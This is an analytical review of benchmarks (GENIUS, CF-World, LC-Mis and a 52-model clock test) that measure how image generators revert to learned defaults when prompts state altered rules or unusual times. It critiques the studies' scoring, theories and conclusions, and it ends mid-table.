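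Reasoning also lowered the score of BAGEL's pictures on logic and mathematics from 27.1 to 20.8, although it raised the overall score from 40.5 to 52.7. So writing out the steps doesn't reliably help, even when they are reasonable. Human experts agreed less closely with the judge on reasoning than on image quality, so small differences in the reasoning scores mean little, but the drop in agreement from 64 to 26 is too large to dismiss for that reason.

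These results are good evidence that a generator can understand a rule and still fail to draw it, but they are not evidence that learned defaults cause the failure, because abstract puzzles and geometry problems mostly have no familiar outcome to revert to.

### Whether text answers predict pictures

If a model knows the answer but fails to draw it, it should be able to answer in text most of the questions it draws correctly. This can be checked with the 646 questions that Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote for *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*. A model can answer each question in text or with an image, as with "Who is he?" and "Generate an image of him."

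On the reasoning questions, BAGEL answered 35.7% correctly in text and 5.4% in pictures. It got both right on 2.5%, close to the 1.9% expected if success in text and success in pictures were unrelated. A correct text answer was therefore a poor predictor of a correct picture, and more than half of the correct pictures went with wrong text answers. These figures come from a handful of questions, so the exact proportions are uncertain.

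GPT-Image-1's results fit the "know-but-cannot-draw" account more closely. It answered 73.0% of the reasoning questions correctly in text and 56.1% in pictures. It got both right on 51.0%, compared with the 40.9% expected if the two were unrelated. When its picture was correct, its text answer was also correct about nine times in ten.

BAGEL sometimes answers better in pictures than in text. On instruction-following questions, which ask for changes to an image, it was right in 75.7% of pictures and 59.2% of text answers, so describing an edited image can be harder than editing it.

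Wang and colleagues also tested whether new knowledge passes between a model's text and its pictures. They took about 100 associations, changed some to false ones, such as calling a microwave oven a rice cooker, and trained three models on the changes. Training BAGEL to give the new answers in text greatly improved its text answers but left its pictures nearly unchanged. Training another model, Show-o, on pictures had the opposite effect.

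This supports the suggestion that understanding and drawing rely on partly separate knowledge. It applies less directly to invented rules, because a fact learned through training has to be stored in a model's weights, whereas BAGEL's shared attention gives its image side direct access to a rule in the prompt. However, *What Generation Knows* (October 2026) still describes limited transfer between understanding and drawing in unified models.

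### BAGEL's attention to the prompt

An and colleagues propose a more specific explanation for BAGEL's failures, based on how it attends to the prompt. For each image position, the model computes raw scores, called attention logits, for the tokens in the prompt. The softmax function converts these scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

The team plotted these weights and found irregular noise and isolated spikes across the prompt. They had expected the weights to concentrate on the parts that define the rule. They inferred that BAGEL fails to extract the rule and falls back on its learned defaults.

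The plot suggests that scattered attention causes the failures, but does not establish it. An and colleagues do not report whether attention was more focused when BAGEL followed the rule than when it failed. If attention was equally scattered in both cases, the scatter would not explain the failures. Scattered attention could also result from misreading the rule, since a model that cannot tell which words matter would not focus on them. And a token with a high attention weight barely affects the picture if it has very little information to pass on.

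### Context as a change of weights

An and colleagues use a theorem about in-context learning to connect scattered attention with learned defaults. In-context learning is a model's ability to change its behaviour in response to examples or rules in the prompt, without any change to its weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) showed in *Learning without training* that a prompt's effect on a transformer is mathematically equivalent to a change in its weights.

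The basic idea needs only one attention layer followed by an ordinary layer with a weight matrix W. Let a be the output of the attention layer when the prompt lacks the rule, and a′ its output when the prompt includes it. With the rule, the next layer computes Wa′. To get the same result without the rule, one would have to add the following to W:

ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying ΔW by a gives W(a′ − a), so (W + ΔW)a equals Wa′. For example, using single numbers, suppose W is 4 and the rule changes the attention output from 2 to 3. The next layer then produces 12 instead of 8. Without the rule, the attention output is still 2, so a weight of 6 would also produce 12. The formula gives this increase in the weight from 4 to 6.

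This is the smallest of the many changes to a matrix that would have the same effect, measured by the sum of its squared entries. It has rank one, meaning it is a single column multiplied by a single row. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extended the result and again found a rank-one update. These updates describe a different calculation that would have produced the same output, and the model never computes them.

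An and colleagues adapted the theorem to BAGEL. Because BAGEL also adds the attention output directly to each block's result, they needed a second correction, which shifts the block's bias by a′ − a. They then imagined the prompt arriving one token at a time. Each token changes the equivalent weights a little, and each change can be written as a step of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training.

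This led GENIUS to hypothesize that reading a prompt resembles a short course of training, in which attention determines how much each token contributes. If irrelevant tokens received too much attention, the training would have no clear direction and would be too weak to overcome what the model had already learned.

### Why the theorem does not identify the cause

The equivalence holds whatever the model draws, so it cannot explain why a particular picture failed. Some ΔW accounts for the rule's effect whether the feather's pan or the anvil's pan hangs lower in BAGEL's picture, though the ΔW differs between the two cases. The equivalence also holds whether attention is focused or scattered. Dherin and colleagues point out that it applies to any prompt and any weights, even those of an untrained network, and to layers that do not use attention.

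The comparison with training adds less than it seems to. In ordinary training, gradient descent reduces a loss that measures how wrong the model's output is. Here the loss is defined from the steps themselves, and Dherin and colleagues note that any sequence of weight changes can be rewritten as gradient descent this way. This loss doesn't measure whether the picture obeys the rule, so the theorem gives no meaning to the claim that the steps lack guidance.

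Dherin and colleagues found evidence of a closer resemblance in one setting. They gave small transformers examples of a linear function in the prompt, and compared the equivalent weight updates with those from actual training on the same examples. Both reduced the error in similar ways, and the updates pointed in similar directions. An and colleagues report no comparable experiment on BAGEL with invented rules, which are a very different kind of task from linear functions.

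The theorem also doesn't imply that scattered attention produces a weak update. The size of the update depends on a′ − a, the total change in the attention output. Attention spread over many relevant tokens could change the output a lot, while attention focused on one uninformative token might barely change it. A large update could also push the picture in the wrong direction.

The hypothesis could still be true, but supporting it requires experiments that change the attention and measure whether reversions become rarer.

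### The attention fix

An and colleagues did try changing BAGEL's attention, using a method that needs no further training. First, they prompt BAGEL to list what matters in each image of the prompt. The answer might be "face", "lighting", "all" for an image that BAGEL should edit as a whole, or nothing for an irrelevant image. Next, they score how well each visual token matches these keywords, which gives a relevance map. Finally, they add a bias to the attention logits in some of the model's layers and denoising steps:

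new logit(i, j) = old logit(i, j) + λ · (S_j − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here token i attends to token j, whose relevance score is S_j. The scores have mean μ and standard deviation σ, λ sets the strength of the adjustment, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Tokens with above-average relevance gain attention and the others lose it. BAGEL divides the logits by √d before applying softmax, where d is the dimension of the attention vectors, so a token one standard deviation above average has its attention multiplied by about e^(λ/√d) relative to an average token.

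The keywords identify the useful parts of the images rather than the rule. For the feather and the anvil, they might direct attention to the two objects, but the keyword prompt includes no instruction for BAGEL to find the statement that red things are heavy or to work out its consequences. Such a method should help more with preserving objects from the reference images than with overriding a default, and the results show this.

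The overall score rose from 26.74 to 32.92. The table shows the change on each task under the main judge.

| Task | Rule compliance | Visual consistency | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit patterns | 26.74 → 39.54 | 27.03 → 44.92 | 84.30 → 66.71 |
| Symbols | 29.61 → 36.54 | 16.03 → 26.73 | 76.32 → 67.11 |
| Image rules | 22.50 → 30.45 | 12.50 → 35.11 | 49.17 → 47.84 |
| Prior-conflicting | 22.28 → 23.67 | 17.24 → 36.75 | 74.75 → 57.78 |
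| Double meanings | 33.49 → 34.22 | not scored | 53.67 → 52.75 |

An and colleagues think these gains validate both the method and their theory. But rule compliance improved by 7 to 13 points on the first three tasks and hardly at all on the two that test adaptive inhibition. On prior-conflicting items, the gain was 1.39 points, or about three extra marks out of a possible 202. Under the second judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the score on those items rose from 6.93 to 7.89, and the score on double meanings fell slightly.

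Visual consistency accounts for nearly all of the improvement on prior-conflicting items. With the benchmark's weights, it adds 6.8 points to the combined score for that task. Rule compliance adds 0.8 points, which the drop in aesthetic quality cancels out.

The adjustment probably damaged the pictures, which would explain the large fall of 17 points. The judge's preference for ordinary physics is unlikely to explain it, because BAGEL followed the rules only slightly more often after the adjustment, and its aesthetic score fell by a similar amount on implicit patterns, which do not involve altered physics.

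The experiment shows that changing BAGEL's attention can improve its use of reference images, and probably its handling of newly defined symbols. It gives almost no support to the idea that scattered attention causes reversion, but it is also only weak evidence against that idea, because the keywords did not target the rule. A more direct test would increase attention to the words that state the rule and compare the effect with that of an equally strong boost to randomly chosen words.

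## The CF-World benchmark, which states altered laws of nature at three levels

Each GENIUS item exists in one version, so its score can't show how a model would have done if the familiar result had been the right one. Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, wrote every scenario in three versions: a factual prompt that follows the real laws of nature, an explicit counterfactual and an implicit counterfactual. Their benchmark, CF-World, has 1,091 scenarios and therefore 3,273 prompts. (The turkey of the title comes from a story the paper credits to Bertrand Russell. It expects food whenever the farmer appears, because food has always followed, and is wrong on Thanksgiving.)

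All 14 generators scored lower when a prompt changed a law of nature, even when the prompt also stated what the picture should show. The paper's abstract attributes this drop to learned defaults. Its follow-up experiments suggest that defaults explain part of the drop, but that open models also have trouble applying any rules, including true ones.

### One scenario in three versions

One factual prompt asks for a bottle of water at room temperature, and the picture passes if the water is liquid. The explicit version says that water melts at 100 degrees Celsius, asks for water at room temperature, and adds that it should be ice. The implicit version doesn't mention ice, so the model has to infer that the water is frozen because room temperature is below the new melting point.

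The explicit and implicit prompts differ by one sentence and require the same picture, so the gap between their scores is a fairly clean measure of how much the need for inference lowers performance. Moving from factual to explicit prompts makes the familiar picture wrong, but it also lengthens the prompt and adds a hypothetical law. A matched control would set the melting point at 10 degrees. That law is also false, and the model would still have to compare two temperatures, but the water would be liquid as usual. CF-World's factual prompts include no such law.

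The laws come from middle-school physics, chemistry, biology, geography and sociology, so models are unlikely to fail for lack of specialist knowledge. Lei and colleagues chose the laws, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the prompts and the pass criteria, and human reviewers filtered them. The prompts contain only text, so a model can't fail by mishandling a reference image, as it could in GENIUS.

Some prompts are still open to dispute. One asks for a person "wading" in a swimming pool whose water has infinitely strong surface tension. The expected picture shows the person walking on top of the water, but most models put the person in it. Wading means walking through water, so the verb favours the picture the benchmark counts as wrong.

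### Scoring and the factual gate

A judge model scores each picture from 0 to 1 on three dimensions, and the overall score is their weighted average. Visual integrity, which covers sharpness and anatomy, has a weight of 1 to 3. The assessment point, the pass criterion for that prompt, has a weight of 12 to 16. Logic consistency, which measures whether the rest of the scene fits the real or altered law, has a weight of 7 to 9.

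The three dimensions have weights of 2, 15 and 8, so a flawless picture of liquid water that failed the last two would score 2/25, or 0.08, on the explicit prompt. GENIUS gives far more credit to pictures that ignore the rule, so CF-World's overall score is a much better guide to whether a model followed the instruction. CF-World's score still doesn't count reversions, because Gemini's instructions allow a zero only if a picture fails the instruction completely or returns to normal physics, and only a return to normal physics is a reversion.

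Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL-235B each scored all the pictures. To check Gemini, Lei and colleagues had three trained annotators score 1,000 pictures from FLUX.2-dev and Nano Banana Pro. Gemini's score was usually within 0.125 of the annotators' average. In early tests, Qwen3-VL was too lenient, often giving high scores to ordinary objects when the prompt required altered ones. The team then told it to act as a "strict, adversarial" judge on counterfactual prompts, while keeping it "objective and balanced" on factual ones.

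Gemini's instructions also differ by prompt type. On factual prompts it checks whether a picture "generally captures the main idea", but on counterfactual prompts it is warned that models often draw normal objects and told to check the main subject carefully. Some of the drop from factual to explicit scores may therefore come from stricter marking. This doesn't affect the drop from explicit to implicit scores, because both levels use the same instructions.

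The benchmark also sets both counterfactual scores for a scenario to zero if the model's factual picture scores below 0.5. The reasoning is that a model that can't draw ordinary water in a bottle may produce ice by accident. To choose the threshold, the team asked people whether the main subjects were recognisable in 150 factual pictures, most of them borderline. A threshold of 0.5 agreed with their answers 94% of the time, compared with 82.5% for 0.4 and 86.1% for 0.6.

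Excluding these scenarios would have been better than scoring them as zero, because a model that draws ordinary scenes badly now loses marks twice, and the second loss looks like a failure to handle altered laws. The effect is probably moderate. If every factual picture scored either 0 or 1, BAGEL, with a factual average of 0.73, would fail the gate in 27% of scenarios, and Nano Banana Pro, with 0.93, in 7%. Excluding those scenarios would raise BAGEL's explicit score from 0.29 to 0.40 and Nano Banana Pro's from 0.76 to 0.82, which leaves most of the gap between them.

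### The two summary ratios

Lei and colleagues summarise the three levels with two figures, in which L1, L2 and L3 are a model's average factual, explicit and implicit scores:

prior resistance rate = L2 / √L1

reasoning retention rate = L3 / √L2

For Nano Banana Pro, the prior resistance rate is 0.76 / √0.93 ≈ 0.79 and the reasoning retention rate is 0.67 / √0.76 ≈ 0.77.

A plain ratio such as L2 / L1 would give a high rate to a model that did badly on both levels. The square root prevents this by making each rate the geometric mean of the plain ratio and the ratio's numerator. As a result, the prior resistance rate does not measure resistance to priors alone. A model that scored 0.50 on both factual and explicit prompts would have lost nothing when the law changed, but its rate would be 0.71, below that of Nano Banana Pro, whose score did fall. Among the models tested, √L1 ranges from 0.81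 to 0.96, so the rate is only slightly higher than the explicit score, and the three raw scores are more informative.

### Results by level

The table shows Gemini's scores, ordered from lowest to highest explicit score. The last four models are closed and the others are open. BAGEL-CoT is BAGEL set to write out its reasoning before drawing.

| Generator | Factual | Explicit | Implicit | Prior resistance | Reasoning retention |
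|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-7B | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Show-o2 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| SANA 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| BAGEL | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Lumina-DiMOO | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| OmniGen2 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Z-image | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
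| BAGEL-CoT | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Nano Banana | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Seedream 5.0 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

The open models' average score falls by 0.42 from factual to explicit prompts, and by another 0.14 when they have to infer the result. The closed models' average falls by 0.19 and then 0.13. Qwen3-VL gives Nano Banana Pro only 0.67 on explicit prompts, but it also scores GPT-Image-1.5 and Seedream 5.0 lower than Gemini does, by 0.07 and 0.09, so there is little sign that Gemini favours Google's model here. Both judges score every closed model above every open one on both counterfactual levels.

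The loss on explicit prompts tells us more about cognitive inertia because these prompts don't require a model to deduce anything. If a prompt says that the water should be ice and the model draws liquid, a failure of inference can't be the reason. The loss could come from a strong default, difficulty drawing an unusual scene, confusion caused by the longer prompt, or the stricter marking. Difficulty drawing seems a weak explanation in the water scenario, because ice is familiar, but it is more plausible for a person standing on a swimming pool.

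Scores fall further on implicit prompts, which shows that the models also have trouble with inference. The drop is smallest for Nano Banana Pro, at 0.09, and twice that for GPT-Image-1.5, although the two score similarly on explicit prompts. The open models' drops are harder to compare because most of these models already score low on explicit prompts.

### What written reasoning adds to BAGEL

BAGEL's implicit score rose from 0.15 to 0.26 when it wrote out its reasoning. Lei and colleagues call the benefit marginal, which understates it, though the score is still poor. The relative gain is also larger than on GENIUS, where planning helped BAGEL very little.

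Much of the benefit of reasoning probably came from something more general than deducing the result, such as turning a terse prompt into a detailed description of a picture. The explicit score rose by 0.12, slightly more than the implicit score, although explicit prompts already contain the result. The factual score also rose, by 0.09. The gap between the explicit and implicit scores was 0.14 without reasoning and 0.15 with it. But reasoning may have helped somewhat with inference, since BAGEL's implicit score rose from 52% to 63% of its explicit score.

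The paper suggests that BAGEL deduces the right state and then fails to draw it, because text lets a model separate a law from its usual consequences while the continuous image representation keeps them entangled. This may be so, but the picture scores alone don't show whether the written deductions were correct. The ROVER experiments scored reasoning and pictures from the same attempt, so they are better evidence for a gap between the two.

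### Whether stronger defaults do more harm

Lei and colleagues observe that models with better factual scores, such as Qwen-Image, often have lower prior resistance rates. They infer that stronger priors "actively hinder" counterfactual drawing.

The paper's table mostly shows the opposite, that models with higher factual scores tend to have higher explicit scores too. The four closed models have the four highest factual scores under both judges and the highest explicit scores. Among the ten open models, counting BAGEL-CoT separately, the correlation between factual and explicit scores is 0.92 under Gemini and 0.65 under Qwen3-VL. The gate contributes to this correlation by turning factual failures into counterfactual zeros, but it is unlikely to produce one that strong by itself.

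The Qwen-Image example depends on the judge. With Qwen3-VL as the judge, SANA 1.5, Z-image and FLUX.2-dev have lower factual scores than Qwen-Image but higher prior resistance rates. With Gemini as the judge, seven open models have lower factual scores than Qwen-Image, and all seven also have lower prior resistance rates.

Strong defaults may still be harmful. A model's factual score reflects its general drawing skill and prompt following as well as the strength of its defaults, and those abilities also help on counterfactual prompts, so comparing scores across models doesn't isolate the effect of defaults. Dai and colleagues avoided this problem in a study of social stereotypes by comparing scenarios within one model, Qwen-Image, and found far more reversion in scenes where it had a strong default. A similar analysis of CF-World would sample each scene many times without the altered law,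 measure how consistently the model drew the usual outcome, and check whether the most consistent scenes were the hardest to change.

### Three follow-up experiments

To find out why models fail, Lei and colleagues tested the ten open models on symbolic rules, unusual pairs of objects, and explicit prompts with some nouns replaced by descriptions. Qwen3-VL judged the results of all three tests. The table labels each model as diffusion or unified, following the paper.

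| Generator | Type | Ordinary rules | Altered rules | Common pairs | Rare pairs | Explicit prompts | Reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANA 1.5 | Diffusion | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Z-image | Diffusion | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| FLUX.2-dev | Diffusion | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Qwen-Image | Diffusion | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
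| Janus-Pro-7B | Unified | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Show-o2 | Unified | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Lumina-DiMOO | Unified | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| BAGEL | Unified | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| BAGEL-CoT | Unified | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| OmniGen2 | Unified | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.35 |

### Symbolic rules

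The symbolic test reduces a scene to simple elements so that realistic detail matters less. It has 198 prompts built on 33 rules, each with one or two ordinary versions and four or five altered ones. For gravity, the altered versions include pulls to the left, to the right and upwards. Using several directions is sensible because a model can't get them all right just by reversing normal gravity.

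Most models do badly on the ordinary rules as well as the altered ones, which suggests that learned defaults are not the main obstacle. If they were, models should do well on the ordinary rules. The average for all ten models is 0.38 on ordinary rules and 0.33 on altered ones. FLUX.2-dev scores 0.53 and 0.52, and Qwen-Image scores 0.40 on each.

Failures under ordinary rules are the paper's clearest sign of a missing ability. The learned default and the instruction call for the same result there, so the failure can't be reversion to the default. Lei and colleagues accept that violated priors are not the only cause and that the models also have more general difficulty applying symbolic rules. This is more cautious than their abstract, where they write that reliance on common visual associations "forces" models back to familiar pictures.

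Nine of the ten models score lower on prompts with altered rules than on ordinary prompts, so some of their errors may come from defaulting to the ordinary laws. Janus-Pro-7B falls from 0.19 to 0.07. But the test contains at most 66 ordinary prompts, so a gap of a few points in any one model could be chance.

It is unclear how far the result applies to realistic scenes. Sparse diagrams may be hard to draw simply because they are rare in the training data. Qwen-Image scored 0.84 on CF-World's factual prompts under the same judge, more than double its score on ordinary symbolic rules. BAGEL-CoT had the best explicit score of the open models under that judge but ranked sixth on altered symbolic rules. The symbolic test may therefore measure a somewhat different weakness from the main benchmark.

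### Rare pairs of objects

The test of unusual combinations draws on *Lost in Translation* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2024), which studied prompts such as "a tea cup of iced coke". Midjourney, DALL·E 3 and SDXL, leading generators in 2023, drew the coke in a glass. Iced coke usually appears in a glass, and that association overrides the prompt's request for a tea cup. Zhao and colleagues called this latent concept misalignment, or LC-Mis.

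They started with 50 such pairs that people had found by hand and asked GPT-3.5 to suggest more. People then checked 20 pictures for each of 499 suggestions. For 272 suggestions, none of the 20 pictures was right, and 173 of those 272 fitted the pattern of a hidden third object taking over.

Their remedy first gave SDXL only the object that was likely to get lost, such as the tea cup. Partway through the denoising process, it switched to the full prompt, with an automatic score adjusting the moment of the switch. SDXL then drew at least one correct picture in 20 for more than half of the 173 pairs, all of which it had previously failed every time. Because the method didn't retrain SDXL, the model must already have been able to draw those scenes. This is strong evidence that its earlier failures on those pairs came from a learned default rather than a missing ability.

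Later work used more complex combinations. *Replace in Translation* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025) started from an ordinary scene and swapped its objects one at a time, for example turning a man riding on grassland into a cat astronaut riding on the moon. Its method included 91% of the requested objects when a scene had two, but only 45% when it had five. *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts* (Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues, 2026) described similar conflicts, such as a butterfly in a bee's hive, which conflicts with the model's association of butterflies with flowers.

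Lei and colleagues took 100 of the LC-Mis pairs and had Gemini 3 Pro create a common counterpart for each. For coke in a tea cup, the counterpart might be coke in a glass. These prompts change no laws and require no deduction, so the test comes close to the matched control that the main benchmark lacks. All ten models scored 0.07 to 0.15 lower on the rare pairs than on the common ones.

Learned defaults would explain the drop in every model, but so would having less practice at drawing unusual combinations. The scores don't separate the two explanations, because a picture without the tea cup gets zero whether or not a glass has replaced it. The SDXL result makes defaults the more likely explanation for many of the pairs.

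The effect is modest, however. The models still score 0.80 to 0.90 on pairs that Zhao and colleagues selected because SDXL had failed them completely. Progress since 2023 presumably explains some of this, and a more lenient judge may explain some too. In CF-World, the same judge's scores fall from an average of 0.81 on factual prompts to 0.35 on explicit ones. The prompts differ too much to compare the scores by simple subtraction, but these models evidently find an unusual combination of objects much easier than an altered law with a stated result.

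Lei and colleagues also conclude that rules are the bigger obstacle, partly because Janus-Pro-7B kept only 37% of its ordinary score on altered rules, while every model kept more than 80% on rare pairs. This comparison gives limited support because Janus-Pro-7B's score on ordinary rules was already very low, and five of the ten models, including FLUX.2-dev and Qwen-Image, kept a larger share of their score on altered rules than on rare pairs. The models' poor performance on ordinary rules supports the conclusion better.

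### Replacing nouns with descriptions

In the last experiment, Lei and colleagues returned to the explicit prompts, keeping the altered law but replacing the key nouns in the stated result with descriptions. In the water scenario, "ice" might become "a hard, translucent solid". If a noun evokes an object's usual surroundings and appearance, a description should weaken that association and make the altered result easier to draw.

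All ten models scored higher, but by only 0.03 on average. FLUX.2-dev gained the most, from 0.42 to 0.51. Lei and colleagues reasonably conclude that associations with particular words interfere with the result but are not the main source of failure.

Even the small gain may come from the description's extra detail about what the picture should look like, which would help whether or not the noun was causing trouble. A prompt that kept the noun and added the description would separate the two effects. If it did just as well, the extra detail would explain the gain.

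The paper uses this experiment to divide generators into two groups. In diffusion models, the defaults supposedly depend on surface wording, since rewording raises scores by 0.05 to 0.09. In unified models, they supposedly lie at a deeper conceptual level, since rewording raises scores by no more than 0.02. The paper therefore proposes changing the prompt or text encoder for diffusion models and the internal representation for unified ones.

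Diffusion models gained more than unified models on average, 0.04 compared with 0.02, but four of the ten models don't fit this pattern. The diffusion models SANA 1.5 and Qwen-Image gained 0.01 and 0.02, while the unified models Show-o2 and OmniGen2 gained 0.05 and 0.03. Without FLUX.2-dev, the diffusion average falls to 0.03 and the difference nearly disappears.

The distinction between unified and diffusion models is also unclear. BAGEL counts as unified but produces its pictures by denoising, as diffusion models do, and Niu and colleagues count the earlier Qwen-Image as unified. FLUX.2-dev responds unusually well to rewording, and the reason is worth investigating, but one model is a poor basis for choosing different remedies for the two families.

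## Clocks that show 10:10 whatever time is requested

CF-World's prompts alter laws of nature, so a model has to apply an unfamiliar rule as well as depart from a familiar picture. A request for a clock showing 2:35 involves no unfamiliar rule, since it contradicts no physical law and gives no symbol a new meaning. Image generators still often draw the hands at 10:10. This is the simplest form of reversion, but it doesn't strictly count as cognitive inertia. An and colleagues used that term for instructions that contradict world knowledge, whereas the 10:10 default only reflects how people photograph clocks.

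Clocks also make a clear test, because the angles of the two hands show whether the model followed the instruction. At 2:35 the hour hand is 77.5 degrees clockwise from the top of the dial and the minute hand is at 210 degrees. At 10:10 they are at 305 and 60 degrees. A wrong clock still shows a specific time, so a researcher can count how many errors match the 10:10 default. Neither GENIUS nor CF-World did this.

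### An advertising convention

*Why Is 10 Past 10 the Default Setting for Clocks and Watches* (Karim, Lützenkirchen and colleagues, 2017) reports that watch advertisements have commonly shown 10:10 since the 1950s. In the 1920s and 1930s the usual time was 8:20. Both settings are symmetrical and leave the maker's logo visible, but 10:10 looks more like a smile. The team showed 46 people photographs of 20 watches, with each watch pictured at 10:10, 11:30 and 8:20. Participants found the watches most pleasant at 10:10, although none noticed that the pictures showed only three different times.

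Clock photographs collected from the web are also skewed towards 10:10. In *It's Time to Get It Right*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) gathered 12,483 images to train vision-language models to tell the time. Times such as 10:10 were so common among the candidate images that the team kept only some of the images showing them. Even so, the final set has 1,759 images with an hour of ten, compared with an average of 1,040 per hour and 754 for six, according to the paper's supplement.

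Many of these images came from large sets of captioned web pictures, the kind of data generators learn from. Advertising is therefore a very plausible source of the default, but none of these studies examined the training data of the generators that draw 10:10.

### Fifty-two generators, three clocks per picture

The largest test of the default is by Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, and covers 52 models available on Magnific, a commercial platform that gives access to many companies' generators. Every picture was to show three identical clocks in a row, either wristwatches, wall clocks or alarm clocks. The requested times were 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20, in an order that changed between rounds. The description of the clocks and the scene stayed the same, and only the request about the time varied:

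- *No time.* The prompt left the hands free, which reveals the default.
- *Digits.* The prompt listed the three times as numbers.
- *Words.* The prompt described where each hand should point. For 2:35, the hour hand was to point seven twelfths of the way from the 2 to the 3, and the minute hand exactly at the 7.
- *Words plus reference.* The prompt added a drawing of three plain dials with the hands at the correct angles. A script drew the dials, without any generative model.

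All 52 models received the prompt without a time. The 20 current models also received the other prompts, except that two of them don't accept this kind of reference image.

Two AI models read the clocks without being told which generator had made each picture or what time the prompt had requested. They reported the position of each hand, and a script counted a dial as correct if the minute hand was within five minutes of the target and the hour hand within 0.6 of an hour. The two readers agreed on 96% of dials. A third model and, in a few cases, Cazzaniga settled the rest.

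AI models used to read the clocks may also default to 10:10, so their readings call for some caution. Choi and colleagues show ten clock photographs that several models misread. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read four of them as 10:10, though none showed that time. Unusual dials cause even more errors. In *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time*, Fu, González and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4.1's average error rose from about four minutes to about an hour when the hands were thinner and had arrowheads.

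Cazzaniga used newer readers and has not yet had people check a sample of the dials on which the readers agreed. But a bias toward reading 10:10 can't explain much of the result, because the same readers, still without seeing the prompt, read only 5% of dials as 10:10 when the generator had a reference image.

### What changed the time on the clocks

When the prompt gave no time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the pictures from all 52 models. The table shows results for the 20 current models, except the last row, which covers 18.

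| Request | Pictures with all clocks correct | Pictures with all clocks at 10:10 | Dials correct | Dials at 10:10 | Dials showing anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No time | no target | 69% | no target | 74% | 26% |
| Digits | 34% | 21% | 43% | 25% | 32% |
| Words | 30% | 18% | 46% | 22% | 31% |
| Words plus reference | 75% | 2% | 83% | 5% | 12% |

Writing the time in the prompt reduces the share of dials showing 10:10 from 74% to 25%, but about two thirds of the pictures still contain at least one wrong clock. Describing the hands in words does no better than giving the time in digits (difference of −4 percentage points, 95% confidence interval −10 to +1).

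The reference drawing helps far more. On the 18 models that accept it, the share of fully correct pictures rises from 38% with digits to 75%, a gain of 37 points (confidence interval 28–45). The interval widens to 21–54 points if the 18 models are treated as a sample from a larger population of similar models.

Cazzaniga repeated the experiment on a second platform, Higgsfield, with the 12 current models that both platforms offer. On Higgsfield, 54% of pictures were fully correct with digits, 50% with words and 81% with the reference. These results were within five points of the same models' results on Magnific. The gain from the reference was smaller, at 22 points, mainly because several of these models already did well with digits. The repeat shows that the result doesn't depend on one platform's settings, but it tested no new models.

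Many of the clocks counted as correct were only roughly correct. When the tolerances are halved, the share of fully correct pictures on Magnific falls to 19% with digits and 17% with words, but only to 69% with the reference.

The failure of the worded description is surprising because every model in CF-World scored higher when the prompt stated the visible result. With the description, the model no longer has to work out where the hands point at 2:35, so that step doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. The results may differ partly because "ice" names something familiar, while the model still has to convert "seven twelfths of the way from the 2 to the 3" into an angle.

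### How many errors are reversions

With digits, the 20 current models drew 540 dials, of which 231 were correct, 136 showed 10:10 and 173 were wrong in some other way. The 10:10 dials make up 44% of the 309 wrong ones. If the hands had pointed in random directions, about 1% of dials, or five, would have met the study's definition of 10:10, so the default clearly affects the errors.

Of the other 173 dials, 26 had the hour and minute hands swapped, 14 had overlapping hands, four showed the time meant for a neighbouring clock, six were unreadable, and 123 showed some other wrong time. Some of those 123 may be partial reversions to 10:10, for example with the hour hand in the right place and the minute hand still pointing at the 2. The default is also not always 10:10, since a quarter of the clocks showed another time when the prompt requested none. The 44% figure could therefore understate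 the influence of learned defaults.

The models also differ sharply. Flux.2 Max, Flux.2 Pro and MAI Image 2.5 drew every clock at 10:10, whether the prompt gave the time in digits, in words or not at all. When the prompt used digits, these three produced 81 of the 136 reversions to 10:10. The other 17 models drew 228 wrong dials, of which only 55 (24%) showed 10:10.

### A strong default does not always win

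The next table shows ten of the 20 current models. The first column of figures gives the number of dials, out of 27, that showed 10:10 when the prompt gave no time. The other columns give the number of fully correct pictures out of nine.

| Generator | 10:10 by default | Digits | Words | Words plus reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 2.5 Flare | 6 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT 2.5 Sunburst | 4 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
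| Seedream 5 Pro | 24 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
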